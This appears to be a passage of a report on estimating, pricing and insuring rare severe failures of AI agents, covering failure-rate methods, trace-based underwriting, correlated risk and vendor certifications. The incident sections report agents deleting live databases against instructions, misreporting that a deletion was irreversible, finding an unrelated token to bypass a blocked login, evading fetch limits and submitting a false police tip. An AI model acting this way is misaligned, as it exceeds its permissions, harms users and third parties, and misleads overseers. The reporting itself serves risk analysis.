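Researchers are developing ways to estimate the rate of rare failures without waiting for them to happen. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected failures as the number of queries times the failure rate per query, so models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in the failures they produce at scale. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that even among models with more than 99.9% accuracy, failure rates varied by up to 2.4 times. It tests models mostly on the questions they are most likely to get wrong, then corrects the estimate for that selection. For models with error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%, the standard error was about 1% of the estimate.

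The usual tests of AI agents are much too small to reveal failures this rare. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, partly on simulated customer service in which agents issue refunds and change bookings. Reliability improved only slightly over that period, even though the models became much more capable. The newest models broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation for every model. The researchers left safety out of their overall reliability score, reasoning that an average hides an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%.

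The customer-service test ran each of 26 tasks five times under each set of conditions. If a model completed all 130 runs without a severe failure, and the runs were independent, the rule of three would put its severe failure rate below 2.3%. Runs of the same task are unlikely to be independent, so the real bound is weaker.

One way to learn more from a small test is to estimate how likely each query is to produce the harmful behaviour, even if the model's first answer was harmless. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) take the ten queries with the highest probabilities, fit a curve to them, and extend it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

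That accuracy is impressive for a forecast, but being off by a factor of ten makes a large difference to the travel company's expected loss. If the true probability of the mass cancellation is 1%, an estimate of 0.1% gives an expected loss of $30,000, which makes the agent look nearly free of risk. An estimate of 10% gives $3 million, which would end the project.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a way to estimate the rate of a rare failure from relatively few outputs. Developers often give a model extra training to suppress an unsafe behaviour, which shifts the probabilities the model assigns to each next word. The method reverses and exaggerates this shift until the failure is common enough to count, then calculates how rare it was before the reversal. Using up to about 1,000 labelled outputs, it estimated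 rates as low as roughly one in 100,000, and 37 of its 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

The method has two drawbacks for a company that buys AI. It requires the model's full word probabilities from before and after the extra training, which the developer has but the buyer of a closed model does not. Also, a rate of one in 100,000 is still 200 times the one in 20 million that the travel company cares about.

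*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that requires only a model's answers. It starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the worst answers, varies them, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach answers as bad as those that one random prompt in a thousand would produce. As few as 200 prompts were enough for an estimate. But Eshra and colleagues generate the prompts mathematically instead of collecting them from customers, and they warn against reading the results as estimates of how often a behaviour occurs in use. The two behaviours they measured, overlong answers and repetitive answers, are also much less severe than a mass cancellation.

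OpenAI has the most realistic approach to forecasting misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they saw after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21, for a behaviour in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

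A travel company could copy this by replaying last year's 200,000 cases with simulated versions of its booking tools. That would be a much better test than a pilot, but even if no severe failures appeared, the rule of three would still allow up to three a year. Williams and colleagues likewise admit that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a million simulated ones. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of analysis as still at an early stage, which seems fair.

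It is more practical for the company to split the failure into parts that are each common enough to test. Suppose the agent tries to cancel far too many bookings once in every 100,000 cases, or twice a year, and the booking system blocks all but one in 200 of these requests. Two attempts a year times one in 200 gives the 1% yearly chance. To support the first figure, the company would need about 300,000 clean replays. To support the second, it could send the booking system 600 fake requests and check whether it blocks them all. Together, these tests need far fewer than the 60 million cases required to test the whole failure directly.

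The saving depends on the agent and the block failing for different reasons. A fixed limit in the booking software would probably meet that condition. A second AI model that reads the same confusing message might make the same mistake as the agent, and then the company couldn't multiply the two failure rates to estimate how often both fail.

### Trace-economic underwriting

Even a good estimate of a model's failure rate would not be enough for an insurer to set a price, because the same mistake can be harmless at one company and ruinous at another. Xu and colleagues therefore price each job separately, with a method called trace-economic underwriting. A job consists of one customer, one task and one trace, which is the log of everything the agent did. The agent must have a defined role, with fixed kinds of task and limited permissions, or its past jobs would have too little in common to learn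 from.

In one of their examples, an agent has to repair the way a program reads dates and then update a live customer database. Of the ten actions in its trace, eight read files, run tests or check results, one edits the program, and one overwrites live records without a trial run. The method sorts each action into a class, such as read, write or delete, and gives the action five scores by fixed rules. The table shows the scores for the database update.

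| Score | What it measures | Database update | Weight for coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | How hard the action is to undo | 0.90 | Multiplies the rest |
| Blast radius | How much the action affects | 0.85, rescaled to 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Uncertainty | How unsure the agent's choice is | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Timing | Whether someone could still catch an error | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Attribution | Whether the log would prove the agent caused the loss | 0.90 | 0.25 |

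The action's overall score is 0.621, which is its irreversibility times the weighted sum of the other four. Because irreversibility multiplies everything else, the eight harmless actions score zero no matter how uncertain or wide-ranging they are. The program edit scores 0.081.

The method then combines the ten scores into one for the whole job. It gives 60% of the weight to the average and 40% to the worst actions, so that safe actions don't mask a dangerous one. The combined score here is 0.290, which a standard S-shaped curve converts into a 22.1% chance of a loss.

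The last step turns the chance into money:

expected claim = chance of loss × strength of proof × insurer's share × average payout

The payout is the loss minus the deductible (the first part of the loss, which the customer pays), up to the policy's limit. In the database example, Xu and colleagues leave out the deductible and limit and multiply 22.1% by a typical loss of $29,200, which gives $6,453. They estimate CVaR95 at about $18,327. With θ at 0.05, λ at 0.3 and a $50 fee, the premium is $12,324.

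Xu and colleagues don't expect companies to pay $12,324 to insure one database update. Their rule is that a person should step in when doing so would reduce the expected loss by at least the extra cost. They assume that a review at a software company costs $80, so a review here would pay for itself if it prevented at least 1.3% of the expected loss.

In simulated portfolios of 5,000 jobs each, charging every customer of a product the same premium missed the correct price by an average of $17,700 per job, while pricing by trace missed it by $569. The flat premium also overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per job, so those customers would leave and the insurer would be left with the high-risk ones.

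Better prices alone didn't reduce severe losses, however. On 1,000 real traces from coding agents, CVaR95 stayed the same under every policy that only changed the premium. It fell by 72%, to $3,069, when the policy also used the traces to pick 18.8% of jobs for a person to check. Stopping every job that used a dangerous type of tool affected 25.7% of jobs and left CVaR95 higher, at $5,018.

The pricing result is less impressive than it looks, because the simulation almost guarantees it. The program draws a hidden chance of failure for each job and uses it both to generate the action scores, with some random noise, and to calculate the correct price. On 5,000 real coding traces, the method rated a failed job as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

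Xu and colleagues set the dollar losses by rule, using public incidents as a guide to scale, not insurance claims. An expert checked 300 traces and accepted 295 of the labels unchanged, but was reviewing suggestions that were already filled in. The researchers accept that this check supports the labels but not the size of the losses. They describe the results as evidence about which policies work better, not as rates an insurer could charge.

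The S-shaped curve is a bigger problem for the travel company. With its default settings, the curve gives a job with a risk score of zero a 4.7% chance of failure, nearly a million times the one in 20 million that the company wants to price. An insurer can refit the curve using past jobs with known outcomes, but a small sample will contain no mass cancellations. Trace-economic underwriting is therefore much better at finding risky jobs than at estimating how rare a disaster is.

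### When a human check pays for itself

The travel company's severe failure adds only $1.50 of expected loss to the average case ($300,000 divided by 200,000 cases). Xu and colleagues assume that a customer-support review costs $45, so checking every case would cost $9 million, far more than the expected loss. The company may only need to find and check the risky jobs.

But suppose that all of the danger lies in the 2,000 cases a year that involve group bookings. Each of these carries $150 of expected loss. A $45 review pays for itself if it catches more than 30% of the severe failures. If it catches 90%, the yearly sums change as follows:

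| | Without review | With review of group bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of review | $0 | $0.09m |
| Premium at a 1% chance | $0.96m | $0.10m |
| Gain left at a 1% chance | $0.04m | $0.81m |
| Gain left at a 2% chance | −$0.92m | $0.72m |

The review raises the gain and makes the unknown probability matter much less. With review, the agent is clearly worthwhile whether the chance of failure is 1% or 2%, so the company no longer has to know which it is. The 90% catch rate is an assumption, and people who approve 2,000 harmless requests in a row tend to stop reading them. But a company could measure within a week how many planted mistakes its reviewers catch.

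Limiting the size of the loss works even better. If the booking system cancels at most 100 bookings per request, one bad request costs no more than $75,000, and the agent would stay profitable even if this happened every month. Like the retailer, the company would also need a daily limit. It can set both limits without estimating the probability of a one-in-20-million event.

### Why a shared model defeats diversification

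An insurer can price a rare disaster without knowing which customer will have it, provided it has many customers whose disasters are unrelated. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies like the travel company, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $30 million, and collects $0.96 million a year from each. It expects ten failures a year, costing $300 million, and its $960 million in premiums would cover 32. If the failures are independent, there is less than a 1% chance of more than 18 in a given year.

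Now suppose that all 1,000 companies use the same model, and that the 1% is the chance of a flaw in that model which causes the failure everywhere at once. Each company's expected loss is the same as before, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $30 billion in the other. Even if the flaw hit only 4% of the customers at once, the insurer would owe $1.2 billion, more than it collects in premiums.

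Adding more customers doesn't help. Xu and colleagues show that as the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss settles at

q × (1 − q) × (μ₁ − μ₀)²

where q is the chance of the shared event, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average losses per customer in years with and without it. In the example, q is 1%, μ₁ is $30 million and μ₀ is zero. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is about $3 million per customer, whether the insurer has 1,000 customers or a million. If the failures were independent, it would be about $94,000 with 1,000 customers and $3,000 with a million. Xu and colleagues also prove that if the insurer's funds per customer are below μ₁, its chance of ruin in a large portfolio is at least q.

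The premium formula does not account for many customers having failures at once when an insurer applies it to one customer at a time. The travel company's CVaR95 is $6 million whether its failure is isolated or part of a global one, so its premium is $0.96 million either way. The insurer has to charge extra for this accumulation risk, which Trout and colleagues include as a separate factor in their outline, or else cap its payouts or exclude failures of the underlying model.

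It is uncertain how much of the risk is shared in practice. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments. They cite a 2025 OpenAI update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering for all its users until the company withdrew it, and a security flaw that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. Researchers found most known flaws of this kind before anyone exploited them at scale.

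Several things reduce the danger. Each provider offers several families of models that fail in different ways, many software developers keep a backup from another provider, and companies replace the technology so often that old flaws don't last long. Trout and colleagues conclude that accumulation risk from AI is currently low, or manageable through exclusions, though they expect this to change quickly as companies come to depend on a few providers for more important work. (The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in insurers taking AI risk seriously but also in their believing that they can cover it.)

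Backup models probably help more with outages than with the travel company's problem. An outage is obvious, so the software can switch providers within seconds. If a flawed update makes the agent cancel the wrong bookings, the company has to discover the mistake before it can switch, and by then 40,000 travellers may need new tickets.

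## What severe AI failures have cost so far

The retailer's $20 million weekend loss and the travel company's $30 million cancellation loss are invented examples. Real companies have lost far more through automated decisions, but the two best-documented cases predate today's AI agents. The losses these agents have caused so far were either small or never quantified by the companies.

| Case | What the system did | Published cost | Who bore it |
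|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Sent unintended share orders for 45 minutes | More than $460 million | Shareholders |
| Zillow Offers, 2021 | Overestimated what homes would sell for | $881 million loss in the home-buying business that year | Shareholders, and staff who lost their jobs |
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted a live database | None | The user, whom Replit promised a refund |
| Deloitte Australia, 2025 | Invented references in a report for a government client | Last instalment of a fee of about A$440,000 | Deloitte |
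| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted a live database and its backups | None; 30 hours of disruption | PocketOS, its customers and its hosting company |
| Anthropic, reported October 2026 | Filed a false police tip, among other actions | None | Anthropic and the owners of the websites |

### Two losses that reached the accounts

In 2012 Knight Capital, a US share-trading firm, lost about four times its previous year's profit when its ordinary trading software, which was not AI, malfunctioned. In late July it began installing new code on its eight servers, and a technician missed one. On 1 August, old code on that server began sending orders, and it kept sending them because it no longer registered that the market had filled them. Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks before staff stopped the software. Within days, investors put in $400 million in return for most of the company. The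 US market regulator later fined Knight $12 million.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the stray trades, but the software didn't enforce it. The retailer's cap on total daily refunds would be just as useless if it relied on an employee to notice a breach over a holiday weekend.

Zillow, a property website, bought homes directly from their owners through Zillow Offers and used an algorithm to forecast what each would sell for a few months later. In 2021 the forecasts were too high, and Zillow ended up owning thousands of homes worth less than it had paid. It wrote off $304 million in one quarter, closed Zillow Offers and cut about 25% of its staff. The algorithm was only part of the cause, since Zillow was also trying to buy homes as fast as it could.

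Both losses were easy to measure. Knight had to sell shares it had never meant to buy, and accounting rules require a company to write down homes it can't sell for what it paid. The cost of a deleted database is mostly staff time, annoyed customers and missed sales, which show up in the accounts as ordinary wages and slightly lower revenue. A company could lose a lot of money because of an agent without any line in its accounts showing it.

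### Agents that deleted live data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software founders, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to make no further changes. It also wrongly reported that the deletion could not be undone, but Lemkin recovered the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised a refund, and the company began separating test databases from live ones.

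The PocketOS case did more damage. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. Its founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how Cursor's coding agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when its login details didn't match. The agent looked for another way in and found an access token (a kind of password for software) in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, without knowing that it also allowed deletions across the company's whole account at Railway, its hosting provider. The agent used it to delete a storage volume, guessing that this would affect only the test environment. Within nine seconds, the deletion wiped the live database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. The newest remaining backup was three months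 old.

The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, and contacted a lawyer.

PocketOS was lucky that Railway kept its own separate disaster backups. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. According to Tom's Hardware, the recovery was apparently complete. Neither Crane nor Leib gives a dollar figure for the incident, but Crane mentions an earlier case in which an agent deleted a website's content system, with a reported figure of $57,000.

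Much of the cost fell on the rental firms, which had not chosen to use a coding agent. A business case that counted only PocketOS's own losses would omit those costs, except for the risk that the firms sue or switch providers.

The case also weakens the travel company's plan to test its agent and its booking system's block separately and multiply the two failure rates. Railway had a safeguard too, since it normally delays deletions so that customers can reverse them, but the agent used an older interface without the delay. An agent that tries other routes when its first one fails is more likely to find an unguarded route than a test that sends 600 fake requests through the main one.

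Crane's written safety rules did not stop the agent either. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. A model's later explanation of its behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, but the rules were certainly in the agent's instructions.

Even so, Crane told Leib that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would keep using it every day. He also said, "I thought we were protected." The disaster changed his view of the safeguards much more than his view of whether to use agents.

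### Unintended actions on real websites

The PocketOS agent's search for another token has parallels at the company that made its model. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that its Claude models took during tests and internal work:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
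- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on what the model could fetch.

In most of these cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic calls this "persistence".

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026 the model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages at the time. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

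Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact, and rates them as significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request. The visible consequences have mostly been for Anthropic, which suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations and is changing how it trains its models.

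*A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists several similar cases at other developers. In one, OpenAI discovered that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. OpenAI also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had safety concerns. As described for the retailer, refusing to deploy is a way of taking a possible loss into account, though here the vendor made the decision, not a customer.

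The most worrying detail for ordinary companies may be how long these events went unnoticed. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip 81 days after Claude submitted it, and only because Anthropic told them. Ortutay reports that AI agents made crude and apparently failed attempts to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. The research lab Transluce reported the attempts to the Canadian government on 28 September. Transluce did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI, though the tactics matched other activity that it did confidently attribute to the company. AI developers have far more reason than a retailer to search their agents' logs, so if they take months to find such actions, some companies probably never find theirs.

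### Errors in paid work

Deloitte's Australian firm lost money over a much more ordinary mistake. In 2025 it gave a government department a report on welfare compliance, having used a generative AI model for part of the work. The report cited nonexistent works and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. After a university researcher noticed the false citations, Deloitte issued a corrected version and repaid the last instalment of its fee. Even a full refund would have been trivial for a firm with revenue in the billions, but the damage to its reputation is harder to measure.

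Lawyers have paid similar sums. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, describes cases in New York, Utah and California in which lawyers filed briefs citing precedents that AI tools had made up. The New York court imposed a $5,000 penalty, and the California lawyers had to pay the other side about $31,000.

Snape (2026), in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*, reports that underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer accepts, are seeing rising losses as law firms adopt AI. (E&O stands for errors and omissions, the insurance that covers professional mistakes.) Law firms are deployers, so this is some of the better evidence that ordinary users of AI are starting to lose money. But it rests on underwriters' impressions, and losses that have risen from almost nothing may still be small. Insurers may well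 record such claims as legal malpractice, and a count of AI incidents would then miss them.

### Who appears in the counts

Individual cases can't show how common severe failures are, so it helps to look at totals. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026), written for the insurance trade, reports a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Companies that deploy AI rarely appear in it so far. The harm has fallen first on others, through deepfakes and copyright disputes.

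The largest known losses fell on an AI vendor and on victims of AI-enabled fraud, rather than on companies whose own AI failed. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit, which *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (Tufts Now, 2026) calls the largest copyright settlement in history. The lawsuit was about how Anthropic obtained its training material, not about anything a deployed model did. Companies that never bought AI have also lost money to criminals who use it. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) cites $893 million in AI-enabled fraud reported to the FBI in one year, and a $25.6 million loss at the engineering firm Arup, where everyone else in the conversation was a deepfake. Arup would have lost the money whether or not it deployed AI itself.

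Lawsuit totals combine all of these. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the insurance firm Testudo counted more than 700 US lawsuits related to generative AI from 2020 to 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Yearly filings grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and by 137% in 2025 alone. These rates imply that plaintiffs filed about half of the suits in 2025.

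The 978% increase starts from a base of about 30 suits a year, so it is less dramatic than it sounds. Nearly a quarter of the cases concern patents or copyright, and these usually have more to do with how a vendor built its product than with how a customer's system behaved. One count found 249 lawsuits and the other found more than 700, which suggests that the total depends heavily on how an AI lawsuit is defined.

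Gallagher Re concludes that companies that deploy other companies' AI tools bear most of the risk. This seems to contradict the study that Sellers reports, but both can be true because a contract can make a company responsible for losses that haven't happened yet, and counts of incidents or lawsuits wouldn't include those losses.

### Lawsuits are growing more slowly than use

A rising number of lawsuits may only mean that more people are using AI. Trout and colleagues try to correct for this by dividing an index of incidents involving advanced AI by an index of how much people use it. Each index combines several data series. To check that the result doesn't depend too heavily on any one series, Trout and colleagues recalculate it with one or two left out.

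One comparison is between lawsuits and spending on APIs, the connections through which companies pay to use AI models in their own software. Lawsuits rose about threefold while spending rose about 25-fold, so lawsuits per dollar fell to 12.1% of their starting level. The Gallagher Re figures also suggest a decline. Filings grew about 2.4-fold in 2025, while Trout and colleagues estimate that business spending on advanced AI grew more than fourfold, which would mean at least 40% fewer lawsuits per dollar in one year.

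This is the best evidence, better than a raw count, that ordinary deployers face little risk of severe failures. Falling prices strengthen it because a dollar buys more use each year, so spending understates the growth in use.

There are reasons to read this ratio cautiously, however. Lawsuits come months or years after the events behind them. Even a constant delay would make the ratio fall if growth in use were speeding up, though not if it were steady. Trout and colleagues expect spending to accelerate in 2026. The ratio also counts every lawsuit equally, so it would fall just as much if each new suit were a hundred times larger than the last. And most of the use it covers is probably chatbots and coding tools, not agents that can issue refunds.

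Even if the ratio is accurate, a company's total exposure also depends on how much it spends on AI. A retailer that spends 25 times as much on AI as before, at 12.1% of the earlier risk per dollar, faces about three times its earlier risk.

### Is the worst case getting worse?

Trout and colleagues don't find their own evidence reassuring, because they think agents are becoming capable faster than they are becoming reliable, which leads companies to give them work where mistakes do more damage. They argue that the worst incidents are growing more severe, citing chatbots that invented refund policies in 2022 and lawsuits over deaths in 2025 and 2026.

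The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the largest loss in a record tends to grow with the number of losses recorded. Suppose that losses of at least a given size become half as common each time that size doubles. The largest of 2,500 losses will then typically be about 25 times the largest of 100, even if each use of AI is as dangerous as before. The lawsuits over deaths are also mostly allegations against companies that build chatbots, and a travel company is unlikely to face one over its booking agent.

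*AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) describes an analysis of 357 publicly reported incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that sells risk evidence to insurance underwriters, coded the incidents by type and severity. Harmful outputs were a small share of the incidents but a disproportionately large share of the most severe ones. A small cluster involved deaths, national security or failures across many companies at once. Kenneally also found that no standard cybersecurity control would have helped in 329 cases, because such controls are designed to detect intruders and an agent acting on valid credentials isn't one.

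The PocketOS case closely matches that finding, because the token worked as Railway had designed it. But the coding is one person's judgment, and her company benefits if underwriters think ordinary controls are inadequate. The coding also covers only one year, so it can't show whether severity is rising.

Changes in the mix of incidents don't settle the dispute either. TIME reports that malicious use, such as scams and disinformation, has grown the most, with reports up eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. Malicious use could keep growing for years without any company's own agent becoming more dangerous.

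Trout and colleagues begin with the more convincing reason to expect larger losses, which is that each company decides how much its agent can reach. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 40% of large companies said they were scaling agents up. The PocketOS agent could delete everything because of a permission nobody had meant to give it. If companies connect agents to more systems without checking such permissions, the largest possible loss will grow even if the agents make fewer mistakes.

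### How many disasters could stay hidden?

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) warns that its incident data are probably unrepresentative in scope and frequency, partly because of what people choose to report. It also finds that most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system. The rental firms' customers are an example, and a customer who arrives to find no car has no way of knowing that an AI agent was the reason.

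McKinsey's trust survey gives a rough idea of how many AI incidents go unreported. If 8% of companies had an AI-related incident, as in the survey, then 8,000 out of 100,000 companies would have had one, compared with 713 incidents of every kind in the study that Sellers describes. Most of the unreported incidents are presumably minor, but nobody can confirm that from the public record.

Court records also have gaps. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares recorded AI incidents with opinions from US federal courts. AI system failures and limitations account for 261 incidents, or 26% of the total, but have no clear counterpart in the opinions. These failures may have done little harm, but harmful failures can also go without a court opinion. A company that loses money because of its own AI agent can sue only the vendor, and the contract may rule that out. Disputes that end in a settlement or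 private arbitration usually produce no opinion.

Severity ratings are even less reliable. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* explains how its tracker uses a language model to rate incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. The model rates each incident on 13 kinds of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. MIT says the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. But "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind, so if a company doesn't disclose a financial loss, the incident may be rated negligible for financial loss.

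Public records can also overstate losses. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor run by a group of mostly wealthy countries, lists "significant data loss". Railway recovered the data, but Salangsang was still describing the backups as lost in August, nearly four months later.

An absence of reported disasters can help show whether a risk estimate is too high. Suppose that 10,000 companies run agents that could lose $20 million in a weekend, and that each has the retailer's 1% chance of such a loss each year. There would be about 100 such losses a year. If more than about 3% of them became public, the chance of seeing none reported in a year would be below 5%. The share that became public seems likely to be higher than 3%, because a listed company would struggle to hide a loss of that size. So if that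 many companies were exposed and no such loss was reported, the retailer's 1% would be too high for most of them.

If only 300 companies were exposed, there would be about three such losses a year, and a year with none would have a 5% chance even if every loss became public. The result depends heavily on the number of exposed companies, which no published count of incidents or lawsuits includes. The calculation also assumes that companies fail independently. If one flawed model could cause the loss at every company at once, with a 1% chance a year, two years without a loss would be 98% likely and would be almost no evidence about the risk.

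Insurers usually fill gaps like this with their own past claims, but Xu and colleagues note that no history of closed claims for AI agents exists yet. Allen (2026) argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that data on both the frequency and the severity of losses are missing, and proposes a federal incident database. The database would help estimate severity only if companies had to report how much they lost. Estimating frequency would also require counting the companies that run agents with the same access and have had no incident.

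## What vendor checks reveal about failure

Most companies have had no AI disasters of their own to learn from, so a buyer who wants to know how an agent might fail usually has to ask the vendor. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that audits, procurement standards and due diligence can help put a price on AI risk alongside regulation. If so, it might not matter much that the retailer's business case has no row for severe failures, because the vendor check could catch the danger, depending on what it examines.

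### Seven items in the file

Suppose the retailer asks its vendor for the usual documents and adds the results of its own pilot.

| Item | What it covers | How often the agent fails for this buyer | How badly it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | The vendor's answers about its own safeguards | No evidence | Some, if the buyer asks what the agent can access |
| SOC 2 report | An auditor's view of the vendor's general controls | No evidence | Almost none |
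| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The vendor's process for managing AI risk | No evidence | Almost none |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Safeguards and tests for a particular agent | Some, for the setup tested | Some, for the setup tested |
| System card | The developer's tests of the underlying model | Little | Kinds of failure, not their cost |
| Benchmark scores | Performance on standard tasks | A rough comparison of models | None |
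| Pilot results | The agent's work on the buyer's own cases | Good evidence on routine errors | Little |

Security questionnaires mostly ask whether a safeguard exists. Trout and colleagues compare this to asking whether a car has brakes instead of measuring how quickly it stops. They also warn that companies applying for insurance often answer these forms wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, and a vendor hoping for a sale has similar reasons to give wrong answers. Even an honest answer can mislead. If the retailer asks whether the agent has a refund limit, the vendor can truthfully say yes, even though the $200 limit would not prevent the holiday-weekend failure.

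Better questions would tell the retailer more about how much it could lose. Trout and colleagues suggest asking whether an agent recommends actions or carries them out, and whether the people in charge of it know the "rule of two". Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three powers: handling input from untrusted sources, reading private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. The refund agent has all three, since it reads strangers' messages, looks up their orders and pays out money. The retailer can work this out without relying on the vendor's honesty.

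A SOC 2 report is an outside auditor's assessment of a service company's general controls. It leaves out risks specific to AI agents, such as unauthorised actions, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The report is still worth having, because a vendor with careless security could leak the retailer's customer data. But even if every control worked, the agent could pay out improper refunds through an account it was entitled to use.

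ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) lists 38 controls in it and explains that a certificate typically lasts three years, with yearly audits. The certificate shows that the vendor has an audited process for finding and treating AI risks, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the certificate does not show that any particular system is safe. Trout and colleagues note that the standard never mentions hallucinations (false statements that a model invents) and leaves each organisation to define its own tests.

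According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risk to the certified organisation, which here is the vendor. The standard also requires a further assessment where a system could seriously affect individuals, groups or society. But the vendor is unlikely to count the retailer's $20 million in either assessment unless it expects to have to pay it.

### The certificate that tests agents

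AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, comes closest to testing what the retailer should worry about. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes an assessment that takes most organisations four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the safeguards, helps to close them, and then tests the agent against hostile scenarios, including attempts to make it use its tools unsafely. An outside auditor reviews the evidence. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm that AIUC accredited to do these audits. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, outside experts must test the agent's use of tools at least every three months.

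These tests are useful, but a clean result can still leave a substantial risk of severe failure. If testers try 300 ways of getting an unauthorised refund and none works, the rule of three lets them be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attempts would succeed. If the true rate were just under 1%, fraudsters who made 300 similar attempts would expect about three successes, and a single wording that works is enough to cause the holiday-weekend failure.

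The certificate may also cover a different agent from the one the retailer is buying. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the assessment includes. Trout and colleagues give the example of two certified agents with the same model and guardrails, one trading shares for a broker and the other summarising documents for a law firm. The possible losses are very different. This matters more now that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, is letting certified vendors add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries in its registry, because a buyer can't tell from the mark alone which setup passed.

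Zeltser worries mainly that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The vendor chooses its own auditor. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on any bad agent they certified. This is a fair answer for losses that the insurance covers, but an insurer pays nothing above the policy limit, so it has less reason to worry about losses from a severe failure that exceed the limit.

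The retailer could get more from AIUC-1 by having its own deployment assessed, because the testers would then work with its actual refund rules and payment system connection. The retailer would have to spend time and money on this, so it would be paying for a safeguard rather than only collecting another document.

### System cards, benchmarks and pilots

A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model and what it found. It can alert a buyer to kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to look for. But most vendors of customer-service agents build on another company's model, so the card doesn't describe the instructions or tools the vendor gives the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that system cards vary widely in how they describe outside testing, often omit the methods, and sometimes don't name the testers.

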